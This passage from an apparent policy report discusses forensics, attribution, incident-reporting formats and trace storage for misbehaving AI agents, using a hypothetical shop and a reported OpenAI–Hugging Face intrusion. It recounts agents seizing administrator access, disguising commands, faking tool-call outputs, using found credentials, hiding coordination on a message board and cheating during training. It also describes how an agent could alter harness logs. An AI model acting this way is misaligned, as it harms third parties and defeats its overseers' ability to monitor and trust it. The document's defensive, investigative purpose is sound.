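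An agent may also get around the harness. If it starts a program on another machine, the harness records the command that started the program but perhaps nothing that the program does later. If the agent has write access to the harness's log, it can change the log. This worry is realistic because, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server and disguised some of their commands. OpenAI concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. That principle suggests sending the log to a system the agent cannot reach.

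Misconfiguration can also make a system's actual access differ from what was intended. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, a record that copied the intended settings into its permissions field would have wrongly shown no internet access. The shop's entry therefore gives both the permission, which covered one website, and the access the network actually allowed, which was unlimited.

*Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a cryptographically signed record of an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. The signature would expose later tampering, but it could not supply anything the harness had failed to capture.

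### Why replay is difficult

An investigator who runs malware on an isolated machine will usually see it do the same thing each time, but an AI agent may behave differently because its model picks each word partly at random. It helps to record the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each choice, and the random seed, the number from which the sequence of random choices starts. Results can still differ slightly on a busy hosted service, because it groups its calculations differently from one moment to the next.

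Small differences accumulate over a long run. If each step had a 99 percent chance of matching the original, all 300 steps of a run would match only about one time in twenty.

Rerunning simulations from the start is also a slow way to find rare behaviour. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, an investigator would need about 30,000 complete runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

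A full trace allows a test that needs fewer resources. The investigator gives the model everything the shop's agent had received before the login and asks for the next step 1,000 times. If the model chooses to log in in 400 of those runs, other customers should expect trouble in similar situations. If it does so in only two, the shop was mostly unlucky. The investigator can then remove the help page and repeat the test. A large drop in logins would show that the page influenced the model's choice.

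This test depends on preparation. Kyriakos Lambros, the security practitioner who publishes RockCyber, argued in the programme for the NIST workshop that forensics fail without a "reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". In the shop's case, the envelope would contain at least the exact model version, its settings, the harness and the outside content.

The model version may be the hardest of these to keep. Once a developer retires a hosted model, a deployer can no longer run the version that caused the incident. A deployer can keep its own copy of a model with public weights, but for other models it depends on the developer. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators secure access to the same version in the same environment, on the developer's premises if necessary. Investigators could run OpenAI's unreleased research model only with access of this kind.

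Outside content is easier to keep, but it has to be saved promptly. The SC Media column warns that an agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page that later changes or disappears. If the shop had saved only the address of the help page, investigators would have found the processor's new wording and no obvious reason for the agent's decision. The saved copy must be the text the agent received, because a website can serve different text to different visitors, and an attacker might show hidden instructions only to agents.

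With the page and the model version, an investigator can estimate how likely the agent was to act as it did and which inputs influenced it. But the processor has cancelled the password, so a replay needs a mock-up of the processor's servers that returns the recorded answers, and the mock-up has no recorded answer if the agent tries something new. Replaying an agent that worked in a group is harder. For one of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests, an investigator would need the contents of the agents' message board at each moment. Even a perfect replay would not show what in the model's training produced the behaviour.

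### Tying an action to an agent

Attribution means linking an action that a victim saw to a particular developer's agent, and it can succeed without explaining why the agent acted. The Hugging Face case depended on matching credentials and names, although agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy", as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs fairly described the behaviour in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

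In the shop's case, the processor has a merchant login, a cloud address and a time. The login leads the processor to the shop, though a thief with the shop's password would have left the same evidence. The shop's harness log contains a matching tool call, once someone corrects for the 40-second difference between the clocks. The log also contains a request identifier, a number that the developer's service assigns to each request for model output. The developer can use that number to find the request, the customer's account and the model version.

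Each step in this chain requires a different company's records, and the processor can start from the request identifier only if the harness attaches it to outgoing traffic. Account data show who registered and who pays, but a criminal can register under a false name.

A signed agent identity could shorten the chain. The company running the agent would sign the agent's requests with a private cryptographic key, and the processor would check the signature against the matching public key. Okta, which sells identity software, is building reference implementations for agent identity and access, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). An individual draft at the IETF also proposes an identity framework for agents.

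A valid signature would show whose key signed the request, but not whether anyone at that company intended it. Criminals will leave the signature out, and an honest company's agent may too if it starts acting outside its instructions. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through other parties' infrastructure and with other people's credentials, which no signing scheme at OpenAI would have covered. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that tool providers could restrict their services to agents with identifiers. That would help where a service can tell agents from people, but it may not be able to when an agent logs in with a person's password.

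Without identifiers, victims have to infer where an attack came from. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a frontier lab because the attack was so sophisticated. He was right, but he could not determine which lab from the attack's sophistication.

A match on credentials is better evidence, but it can also point to the wrong company. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a token from another developer's agent, and a victim who traced only that token would have blamed the other developer. Identifying the right company also does not establish which of its models caused the damage. OpenAI reported that its research model, not GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but Redwood Research notes that confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

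GovAI, an AI policy research organization, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief recommends that lawmakers require more reliable agent attribution and specify what data frontier developers must preserve. These are separate recommendations, but each depends on the other. A request identifier is useless after the developer has deleted the request. Retention periods also affect whether an incident can be explained. A developer that kept its logs for 30 days would have lost its records of the events of May before the Hugging Face break-in happened.

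A legal duty would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not they joined SAFE. It could also cover customers whose data they had agreed not to store by default, because, as Ezell and colleagues note, those agreements make an exception for data that the law requires a developer to keep. If the list were voluntary, the deployer's log might be the only record of what such a customer's agent did.

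## Common formats for describing AI incidents

Suppose a month after the online shop's incident, a travel agency's agent finds an old password for a hotel chain's booking system. It reads a page inviting partners to test their connection and logs in to the chain's servers. The shop titled its report "agent exceeded scope", and the agency titles its own "misuse of valid credentials". Both titles are accurate, and both companies may have saved all ten fields, but someone searching for the terms in one report would not find the other. With a shared format, both companies would use the same names for the model, the action and the mistake, so they could tell that they had seen the same failure.

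*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and classified harms and flaws in incompatible ways. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. Organizations that passed reports on to others seemed to have no machine-readable standard for doing so. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that a reporter often tells only one vendor and does not check whether other vendors' products share the weakness.

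A format also determines whether software can act on a report. The standards body OASIS maintains STIX, the main format for threat intelligence. Its draft *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Document V0.1* describes six kinds of product that should be able to exchange such data, including systems that detect threats and systems that mitigate them. If a report gives a malicious address in the expected field, another company's firewall can block it within minutes, without anyone having to find the address in a PDF and copy it out.

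### What the existing formats describe

Security companies, standards bodies and researchers already have formats for most parts of an incident, though no single format covers all of it.

| Format | Purpose | Main objects | Version or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX | Exchanging threat intelligence | Indicators, incidents, identities, attack patterns, and relationships between them | 2.1, a standard since June 2021; draft corrections in April 2025 |
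| TAXII | Sending STIX between machines | Collections of data that other machines can query | 2.1 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Naming attackers' behaviour | Tactics (an attacker's goals) and techniques (the means) | 18 in October 2025, with about two releases a year |
| MITRE ATLAS | Naming attacks on AI systems | Tactics, techniques and case studies | Techniques for attacks on agents since 2025 |
| CVE | Numbering individual flaws in products | One record per flaw | Record format 5 |
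| CWE | Naming general types of flaw | A hierarchy of weaknesses | 4, with an entry for prompt injection since 2024 |
| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) | Giving security logs a common structure | Event types, such as a login, and objects, such as a user | 1 |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Naming the parts of a model or tool call in a log | Timed steps and their attributes | Still in development in 2025 |
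| OECD reporting framework | Describing harm from AI | 29 fields, 7 of them required | Published in 2025 |
| AI Incident Database | Collecting public reports of harm | Incidents and the news reports about them | More than 1,000 incidents in June 2025 |

A STIX message consists of objects written as named fields in plain text. Separate relationship objects connect them, for example to show that an incident targeted a company. STIX has no object for an AI model or agent. The draft corrections in OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025) add "incident" to the list of report types and Rust to the list of programming languages, but nothing specific to AI.

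MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK and ATLAS. The payment processor's vendor could describe the shop's incident with two ATT&CK techniques, "Credentials In Files" for the old password and "Valid Accounts" for the login. ATLAS is less useful here because it describes attacks on AI systems, and the shop's agent was the intruder. If a criminal had written the help page to mislead agents, ATLAS's prompt injection technique would also apply.

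A CVE number identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, while a CWE entry describes a type of mistake that many products may share. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. CWE has an entry for failing to separate instructions from untrusted text in a model's prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) cites a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, as an example of a CVE record that matters for AI systems.

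Logs are the closest of these formats to an agent trace. According to Daily AI News' *OCSF explained*, OCSF gives products from different vendors one way to represent security events but lets each company decide how to collect and store them. The processor could record the login as an OCSF authentication event, and the shop's harness could record it as a tool call under OpenTelemetry's conventions, which supply standard names for the model, agent, tool and call identifier. An investigator would still have to match the two records by time, account and address, but would not first have to work out that one company's "user" is the other's "principal".

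The OECD framework has no fields for how an attack worked. Bieringer and colleagues point out that none of its 29 fields covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a weakness. *When it comes to AI incidents* proposes extra fields that would apply only to security incidents, because requiring attack details for a human rights complaint would obscure the information that matters. The decision on whether to add these fields could have wide effects because ISO and ETSI, an international and a European standards body, are considering building on the framework. The AI Incident Database draws on research papers and news reports, so it rarely receives near misses that appear only in a deployer's logs.

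### The shop's incident in STIX

In STIX 2.1 itself, an incident is little more than a label. lmodel, a machine-readable rendering of the STIX schemas, lists a name, an optional description, and fields common to all objects. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), a draft, calls this object a "stub" and adds separate objects for events, impacts and tasks. With those additions, and supposing that the agent logged in at 02:19, a simplified encoding of the shop's incident looks like this:

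```
OBJECTS
incident   "Agent login at payment processor" (suspected)
identity   shop
identity   processor
identity   agent "site-check-3" (class: system)
software   model, dated version
software   harness, version 4.2
event 1    02:00        agent reads old password file
event 2    02:19        agent logs in as merchant 8841
event 3    02:19-02:52  agent sends 212 requests to six servers
impact     loss of confidentiality at processor
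task       processor cancels merchant password

RELATIONSHIPS
agent      performed   events 1, 2 and 3
event 2    led-to      task
event 3    causes      impact
incident   targets     processor
```

The incident object also lists its events, impact and task, and each event points to the next. The determination is "suspected" because OASIS recommends that value until investigators are sure.

The draft works well for incidents in which the intruder may not have intended harm. An event need not involve an attacker, and the draft mentions a user's or administrator's mistake as a possible cause. It can also cover near misses, because an analyst can record an incident before anyone has established an impact. The draft also distinguishes between reporting zero affected customers and omitting the count, which means only that the company is not sharing the number.

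Attribution fits less well. The draft's "attributed-to" relationship connects an incident to a threat actor or an intrusion set (a group of attacks that analysts believe one organization carried out). lmodel gives the STIX definition of threat actors as individuals, groups or organizations "believed to be operating with malicious intent". The agent is none of these, and the shop had no such intent. If the processor encoded the shop as a threat actor, other companies' software might start blocking an honest retailer. The processor could use the general "related-to" relationship, but a program could not determine from that that the shop had been operating the agent.

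The next table sorts the rest of the record. Information counts as lost if it remains only as free text, which software cannot reliably act on.

| Field of the record | Fits STIX with the draft extension | Needs a further extension | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Names and versions of model and harness | Temperature | |
| System prompt | | Its text, marked as the agent's instructions | |
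| Inputs | Password file; saved help page and its address | What the agent had in view when it logged in | |
| Outputs and recorded reasoning | | | The agent's remark that the servers were in scope |
| Tool calls and results | Login, 212 requests, six servers | Tool names and returned results | |
| Identities | Agent, shop, account, cloud address | The developer's request identifiers | |
| Permissions and credentials | Merchant login 8841 | Permitted access and actual access | |
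| Human approvals | | What the engineer saw and approved | |
| Alerts | The warning at 02:20 and the response at 08:40 | | |
| Timestamps | Start and end times, and their precision | | The processor's 40-second clock error |

STIX describes the processor's side of the incident much better than the shop's. It has standard objects for the account, the address and the servers, but the agent's instructions, permissions and approvals have to go in extensions. Software that doesn't support those extensions may ignore them, so the reader would see only the stolen-password explanation that the processor's vendor started with.

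A further extension could be fairly small. It would need fields for the agent's instructions, the access it was supposed to have, the access it actually had, and each human approval. It could also point to the full trace, stored elsewhere, and include a hash so readers could check that nobody had altered the trace. Putting hundreds of model calls into STIX objects seems unnecessary when log formats already exist for them.

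### Failures with no signature and no patch

The shop's incident yields two obvious indicators, a cloud address and a merchant login, but neither would help the hotel chain. The address may carry other customers' legitimate traffic by the next day, and merchant login 8841 exists at only one payment processor. Jacob Krell's remark that agent failures have no signature to match is correct here. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish.

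OASIS advises that analysts who have observed something but cannot make an indicator from it can create an attack pattern that names or describes the behaviour. The shop might call its pattern "agent treats a public invitation as permission". If the travel agency used the same name, people could connect the two incidents, but a vendor's software still could not use the pattern to search its customers' logs for the same misunderstanding.

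Bieringer and colleagues argue more broadly that the established ways of disclosing software vulnerabilities do not fit AI flaws. Ordinarily, a researcher tells the supplier about a flaw and waits an agreed time before publishing, so that the supplier can fix it. This works badly if no reliable fix exists, because waiting longer does little to protect anyone and publishing tells attackers what to try.

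They also argue that reports about AI should focus on which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, and in which systems. Almost every model is vulnerable to some known kind of manipulation, so another report that a model can be fooled adds little. Reproducing an attack may require a model or data that the company wants to keep secret. Attacks may also use any of a practically unlimited number of inputs, so there could be far more incidents than a process built for individual software bugs can handle.

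These are good reasons not to rely on CVE alone, but the paper's claim that existing methods are "doomed to fail" is too strong, because many AI security incidents involve ordinary software. For example, a CVE record would suit the package-server flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog, but not the agents' cooperation across tests, which had no equivalent supplier, version or fix. One incident can therefore need both a conventional vulnerability report and a new kind of report.

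Bieringer and colleagues propose disclosure datasets, in which organizations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. Developers could use each batch to strengthen their next models, and would share the cost of preparing it. Batching delays the data, which is a serious drawback for urgent warnings. A quarterly release could not have gotten a warning to the UK AI Security Institute in the day or two before its July evaluation.

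The SAFE proposal would instead have the exchange publish guidance that includes reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. The shop's incident is a reasonable case for trying out all three.

A reusable test would recreate the situation with invented data. It might include a mock website with an old password file, a help page with the processor's original wording, and a fake server that records logins. The hotel chain's partners could each run their own agents through it and count how often the agents logged in. The shop would not have to hand over its trace, and nobody would need its model. To protect trade secrets, Bieringer and colleagues similarly suggest finding the underlying cause and then demonstrating it on a different model with independent data. Their example is a string of text that makes a language model repeat its training data.

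This works only if the investigators have found the right cause. If the shop's agent logged in mainly because it had been instructed to look for weaknesses, a test built around the help page could clear other systems that have the same problem. The test can also miss rare failures. An agent that logs in twice in every 1,000 runs has about an 82 percent chance of not logging in at all during 100 runs. Once a test is public, a developer could train a model to pass it without changing how the model behaves in slightly different situations.

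A detection rule could raise an alert whenever an agent logs in to a domain outside its permitted list. The same rule would work at both the shop and the travel agency only if their logs used the same field names, and OCSF and OpenTelemetry's conventions would help with that. But the shop's harness already had a similar rule, and the engineer opened its 02:20 warning more than six hours later. Staff would also have to check false alarms. If a company ran 50,000 agent sessions a day and the rule fired wrongly in one session per 1,000, there would be 50 false alerts a day.

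A machine-readable policy has the best chance of preventing a repeat, because software can enforce it without an engineer present. A policy that let the shop's agent connect only to the shop's own website would have blocked the login. But each company must write its own list of permitted systems, and the list can be wrong. In the Anthropic test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, a policy that permitted connections to that name would have let Claude attack the real company. Strict blocking also would not have suited the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted its agents to fetch tools from the internet.

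Attackers could forge policies that are published for machines to load. *SAGE* (Lambros, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted five malicious texts in a collection of millions that an AI system consulted, and their attack succeeded 90 percent of the time. The experiment involved documents that a model reads rather than policies that software enforces, but a company that automatically installed a forged policy could be worse off than one with no policy. *SAGE* proposes a hash of each document's contents and an optional signature over the hash. For policies, the signature should probably be required, since an attacker who can replace a document may also be able to replace its hash.

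Tests, rules and policies would complement indicators. Account and server names showed Hugging Face which company's agents had broken in, and STIX can already carry both. Tests, rules and policies would not have identified the company. An agent still has to act through accounts, servers and addresses, so the lack of a signature is mainly a problem for recognizing the same behaviour elsewhere.

### Extending standards or writing new ones

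*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends working with the bodies behind frameworks such as ATT&CK, STIX and TAXII on "extensions and mappings rather than bespoke or parallel taxonomies". One reason is that security teams are more likely to use shared information if it arrives in the systems they already work with. However, the paper's examples are attacks on model weights, training pipelines and the infrastructure that runs models. Standards extended to cover all of these could still lack a way to record an incident in which an agent exceeded its permissions.

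The disagreement with *Mind the Gap* may be smaller than it looks. Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks co-wrote both papers, although different experts drafted different parts of the Gekker agenda. Bieringer and colleagues also want to reuse existing documents, including model cards (standard descriptions of a model and its intended use) and inventories of an AI system's components. They reject the existing reporting process more firmly than they reject the existing formats.

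The best objection to extending STIX is how long it takes. In *STIX Incident Core Extension now Live*, Mates hoped in May 2022 that the first incident extension would become part of the next STIX 2.x release. By July 2024 OASIS had drafted a replacement, because keeping events, impacts and tasks inside the incident object had proved too limiting. The April 2025 draft corrections to STIX left its stub incident object unchanged. Companies can use an extension without waiting for a new edition of the standard, but both the sender and the receiver need software that supports it.

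Designing a format from scratch can be faster, at least at first. FLARE-AI, which took this approach, is a web form with six required fields. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. It produces a report in JSON-LD, a text format that ties field names to shared definitions so that different programs interpret them the same way. If the report names a particular model, the system can add that model's developer and the relevant security bodies to the recipients.

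Longpre and colleagues designed these reports to be compatible with CVE, CWE and existing AI flaw databases, so FLARE-AI links existing formats as much as it competes with them. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or quicker fixes. In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

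Other new formats address narrower gaps. SAGE, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in May 2026, is for written analysis that connects an indicator to a decision about risk. The shop could use SAGE to explain why it tightened its agent's permissions, but not to record what the agent did. The Open Agent Threat Format (OATF) has a software kit at version 0.1, according to its *Security Policy*. Each new format also needs converters. Developers would have to maintain 90 converters to translate directly from each of ten formats to every other, but only 20 if they used one common format in between.

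Judging by the shop's incident, extending STIX looks like the better choice for messages between companies. Much of the record already fits, the missing fields are specific, and security vendors' products can already read the rest. A new schema would have to define accounts, addresses and servers again before adding anything new. The extension would still need a new shared vocabulary for an agent's instructions, permissions and approvals, and names for recurring mistakes such as treating an invitation as permission.

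SAFE could be a good place to agree on that vocabulary. The Linux Foundation says contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the first draft. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell products that would have to read the messages. Axios reports that the draft also calls for independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to participate. Some of them will have no software for STIX, but they could fill in a form like FLARE-AI's, which the exchange could convert to STIX.

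## Storing and processing the records

A STIX message about the online shop's incident would be a few kilobytes and point to a trace stored elsewhere. Someone has to store that trace, and someone has to find the few steps in it that matter. No exchange could afford to read everything its members' agents do, even though storing the text is cheap.

### How large a trace becomes

The size of a trace depends mainly on how the harness saves it. A model keeps no state between calls, so the harness normally sends it the whole conversation so far at every step. The harness can save either the full prompt each time or only the new text (an increment).

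Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, at about 4 bytes each. The model accepts at most one million tokens at once, and the harness drops the oldest text when this limit is reached. With n steps, k new tokens per step, b bytes per token and a limit of C tokens, a run long enough to reach the limit takes up:

```
increments only:   n × k × b
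full prompts:      b × [ k × m(m + 1)/2 + (n − m) × C ],   where m = C/k
```

The increments come to 40 MB. If the harness saves full prompts, the prompts grow for the first 1,000 steps and then stay at one million tokens for the other 9,000. That adds up to 9.5 billion tokens, or about 38 GB.

A large developer could plausibly run 30,000 such agents in a day. METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments with ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and that many of the transcripts it reviewed contained millions of tokens each. The storage costs below assume $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers have charged for ordinary storage. All of these figures are illustrative and don't come from the plans of an actual exchange.

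| What the harness saves | One run | 30,000 runs | Storing those runs for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increments | 40 MB | 1.2 TB | $24 |
| Increments and a 500 KB screenshot at each step | 5 GB | 151 TB | $3,000 |
| Full prompts | 38 GB | 1.1 PB | $23,000 |

Storing each repeated piece of text once (deduplication) removes most of the difference in storage size between full prompts and increments, because each prompt mostly repeats the one before. Some harnesses replace old text with a summary when the context fills up, so the harness must also record what it dropped. Unless the log contains that summary and the step at which it appeared, an investigator can't reconstruct what was in the agent's context when it acted.

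Compression might reduce plain text to a quarter of its size, but it barely shrinks screenshots, encrypted data or files that are already compressed. Agents often compress files themselves. Of the roughly 5,900 files that METR identified on the agents' message board, about 4,500 were compressed with gzip.

The size of tool output is harder to predict, because an agent may download a whole file and read only ten lines of it. OpenAI reports that one agent in the Hugging Face case downloaded a 731 MB private file, as much data as the text of 18 of the runs above. A harness could save only a hash of such a file, but the hash is of little use if the original later disappears. It seems reasonable to copy everything below a size limit, and larger files only when an alert has already fired.

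### Why nobody can read everything

The 30,000 runs contain 300 billion new tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, having a model read them once would cost $600,000, or 25,000 times the cost of storing them for a month. Prices differ widely between models and change often. The same reading would cost $30,000 at $0.10 per million tokens and $3 million at $10. These figures exclude the reading model's own output and any second reading to check the first.

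Processing speed is also a limit. OpenAI at first let METR's investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At the lowest rate, processing one day's runs would take more than five days, so the investigators would fall further behind every day. At the highest rate, it would take twelve and a half hours.

An exchange or a developer therefore has to choose which runs to read. Suppose a text search for suspicious logins and addresses picks out 600 of the 30,000 runs, and a model reads them for $12,000. The model also reads 300 runs chosen at random, for $6,000, to look for problems the search was not designed to find. The total is $18,000, or 3 percent of the cost of reading every run.

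A random sample, like repeated replays, easily misses rare behaviour. With 300 runs, there is about a 95 percent chance of catching something that occurs in one run in 100, but only about a 3 percent chance if it occurs in one run in 10,000. Rare incidents will mostly be found through a good filter or a complaint from the victim.

### How investigators read the Hugging Face records

Hugging Face says that a language model sorting its security alerts helped detect the intrusion, and that analysis agents then helped reconstruct it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the final reconstruction grouped 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which is still a lot for a person to read.

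The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, after commercial models refused to process the log. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data in-house. METR had the same problem at OpenAI until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. An exchange should arrange access to a model that will process its records before an incident occurs.

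OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, and this copy was METR's main source for their communication. It contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents began their messages with "zz", and filtering for that prefix left 1.2 million entries. About 87 percent of these were fragments of files, since agents had split single files over hundreds or thousands of entries. After grouping the fragments by file, METR had roughly 5,900 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. METR and an OpenAI researcher also examined the entries without the prefix, which did not look like deliberate communication.

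Choosing the right transcripts was harder. OpenAI first supplied about 285, most of them selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To test how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, repeated the test on a larger sample, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

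OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's location and found 1,196. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

The first selection missed most of the attack, although OpenAI already knew which attack it was looking for. An exchange would have to find incidents that nobody has described yet, so its filters could easily do worse. METR's test is easy enough to repeat whenever a filter changes. An exchange could take known events, such as logins in a victim's records, and count how many the filter connects to an agent.

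METR next had GPT-5.6 Sol read the roughly 1,300 transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. The model wrote an explanation for every relevant entry and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

OpenAI withheld the exact length of the transcripts. If they averaged 5 million tokens, which is a guess, reading them all twelve times at $2 per million tokens would cost about $156,000. That is compatible with METR's estimate of $400,000 in credits for the whole investigation. At the original speed limit, the twelve readings would have taken more than 32 hours, most of METR's first two-day visit.

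The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR didn't have time to use much of what some of the sweeps found. The agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed faked tool calls. A later search found them in 96 transcripts but still missed some.

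Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would be a fairly cheap check.

METR's data also had gaps that further reading could not fill. Agents had exchanged some files through outside services. The transcripts also lost recent activity when the agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) reset. METR estimates this loss at about 3 to 4 percent of the total. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to its server. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

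OpenAI's own review of millions of training and testing runs found that cheating and unauthorized probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. METR could not have found this, because the training data were outside the scope of its investigation. Outsiders may therefore get a careful account of the incident from an exchange but still depend on the developer for the history behind it.

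### From capture to release

An exchange would have to do this sort of work routinely, with records from many companies. Suppose it receives the online shop's report.

**Capture.** The harness should already be sending each step to a separate log, so that a reset or crash can't erase it. Once someone suspects an incident, the company stops automatic deletion and copies the affected machines before repairing them. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an informal proposal, reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence before interpreting it. In July, OpenAI similarly saved the files in the agents' outside storage account before removing them from public view. Those files included its best clue, the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations, which would have been lost if OpenAI had simply deleted the files to stop the leak.

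**Integrity hashing.** The log gives each record a hash calculated from the record and the previous hash:

```
hash(i) = H( hash(i − 1), record(i) )
```

Changing one record changes every later hash. If the shop sends its latest hash to the exchange every few minutes, it can't later rewrite older records without being detected. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10,000 steps take up 320 KB, less than 1 percent of the size of the text. But hashing doesn't show whether a record was true when it was written. When OpenAI's agents faked the output of a command, the false output went straight into the transcript, and hashing it would only have proved that nobody had changed it since.

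The exchange triages reports by urgency, and a successful login to another company's live servers should be near the top. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. For severe alerts, it expects teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though that is its own judgement in hindsight. An exchange can't pause a member's agents, so it needs the phone number of someone who can.

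Software normalizes the records by converting them to common field names and a common clock. For example, the exchange subtracts 40 seconds from the payment processor's timestamps and keeps the originals in case the correction is wrong.

Missing times are much harder to repair. The transcripts METR received gave only approximate start and end times, so METR looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a date command, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of predictions were within five minutes. However, the test overrepresented stretches with many known times, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. An error that large could make an effect appear to come before its cause, so estimated times should be labelled as estimates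 and include a margin of error.

**Deduplication.** The shop, the processor and the developer may all report the same login, and counting each report as a separate incident would make the problem look more common than it is. The exchange should link their reports as one incident but keep each text separate, because the differences between them are evidence. The travel agency's similar login at the hotel chain is a second incident, even if the descriptions are alike.

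The exchange correlates records by comparing accounts, addresses and credentials across members. Exact matching is fast and takes little compute, but common values match by accident. Suppose 20 members each report 1,000 network addresses a day, drawn at random from a pool of one million shared cloud addresses. Any two members would have one address in common on average, so the 190 possible pairs of members would produce about 190 accidental matches a day. A match on a rare value is much stronger evidence of a connection. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched credentials, a server name and an account name, which are unlikely to have all coincided by chance.

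A human reviewer checks the original records behind each important claim and considers what could have gone missing. In the shop's case, the reviewer would read the login, the help page and the engineer's approval, and leave most of the 212 requests to software. Establishing the cause takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to find the basic facts sooner.

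**Release.** The exchange can send out the misused account name within the hour, a detection rule within days, and an explanation of the agent's behaviour when there is one. Some early statements will prove incomplete. OpenAI, for example, later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that dated corrections record what an organization knew and why its version of events changed. Members of an exchange also need these corrections to identify which of their blocking rules rest on a claim that the exchange has withdrawn.

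### Where to keep the traces

An exchange could hold all its members' traces in a central store. In a federated design, members keep their own traces, and the exchange sends queries to each member. The exchange could also collect only summaries and indicators.

| Design | Speed | Cost | Damage from a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | One search covers all members within minutes | The exchange pays for storage, reading and strong security | An intruder can take every member's traces |
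| Federated | A complete answer waits for the slowest member | Each member pays for its own storage and search tools | An intruder gets one member's traces, or the exchange's questions |
| Summaries only | Fast for known indicators, slow for new questions | Low | An intruder gets short descriptions, some of unfixed weaknesses |

The delay in a federated design is easy to underestimate. If each of 20 members answers within an hour 95 percent of the time, all 20 answer within the hour only 36 percent of the time. A reply of "no matches" may also mean that the member has already deleted the relevant logs, so every reply should give the dates it covers. The questions can be sensitive too, since a company searching for its own password has presumably had it stolen. Some methods can match such values without revealing them, but they don't reduce the delay.

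Storing only summaries would be cheap and fairly safe, but a summary contains only what its writer noticed. METR's early search for deception missed the faked tool calls. If METR had kept a summary of that search and discarded the transcripts, nothing would have been left for the later search.

A combination of central and member storage seems best. The exchange would hold summaries and indicators, members would keep their traces for an agreed period, and the exchange would copy traces only for serious incidents. This is compatible with SAFE's draft, under which members preserve the evidence. The main weakness is that the company with the most to lose from a trace would also control it. Hashes sent to the exchange early would expose any alterations, but they could not recover a deleted trace.

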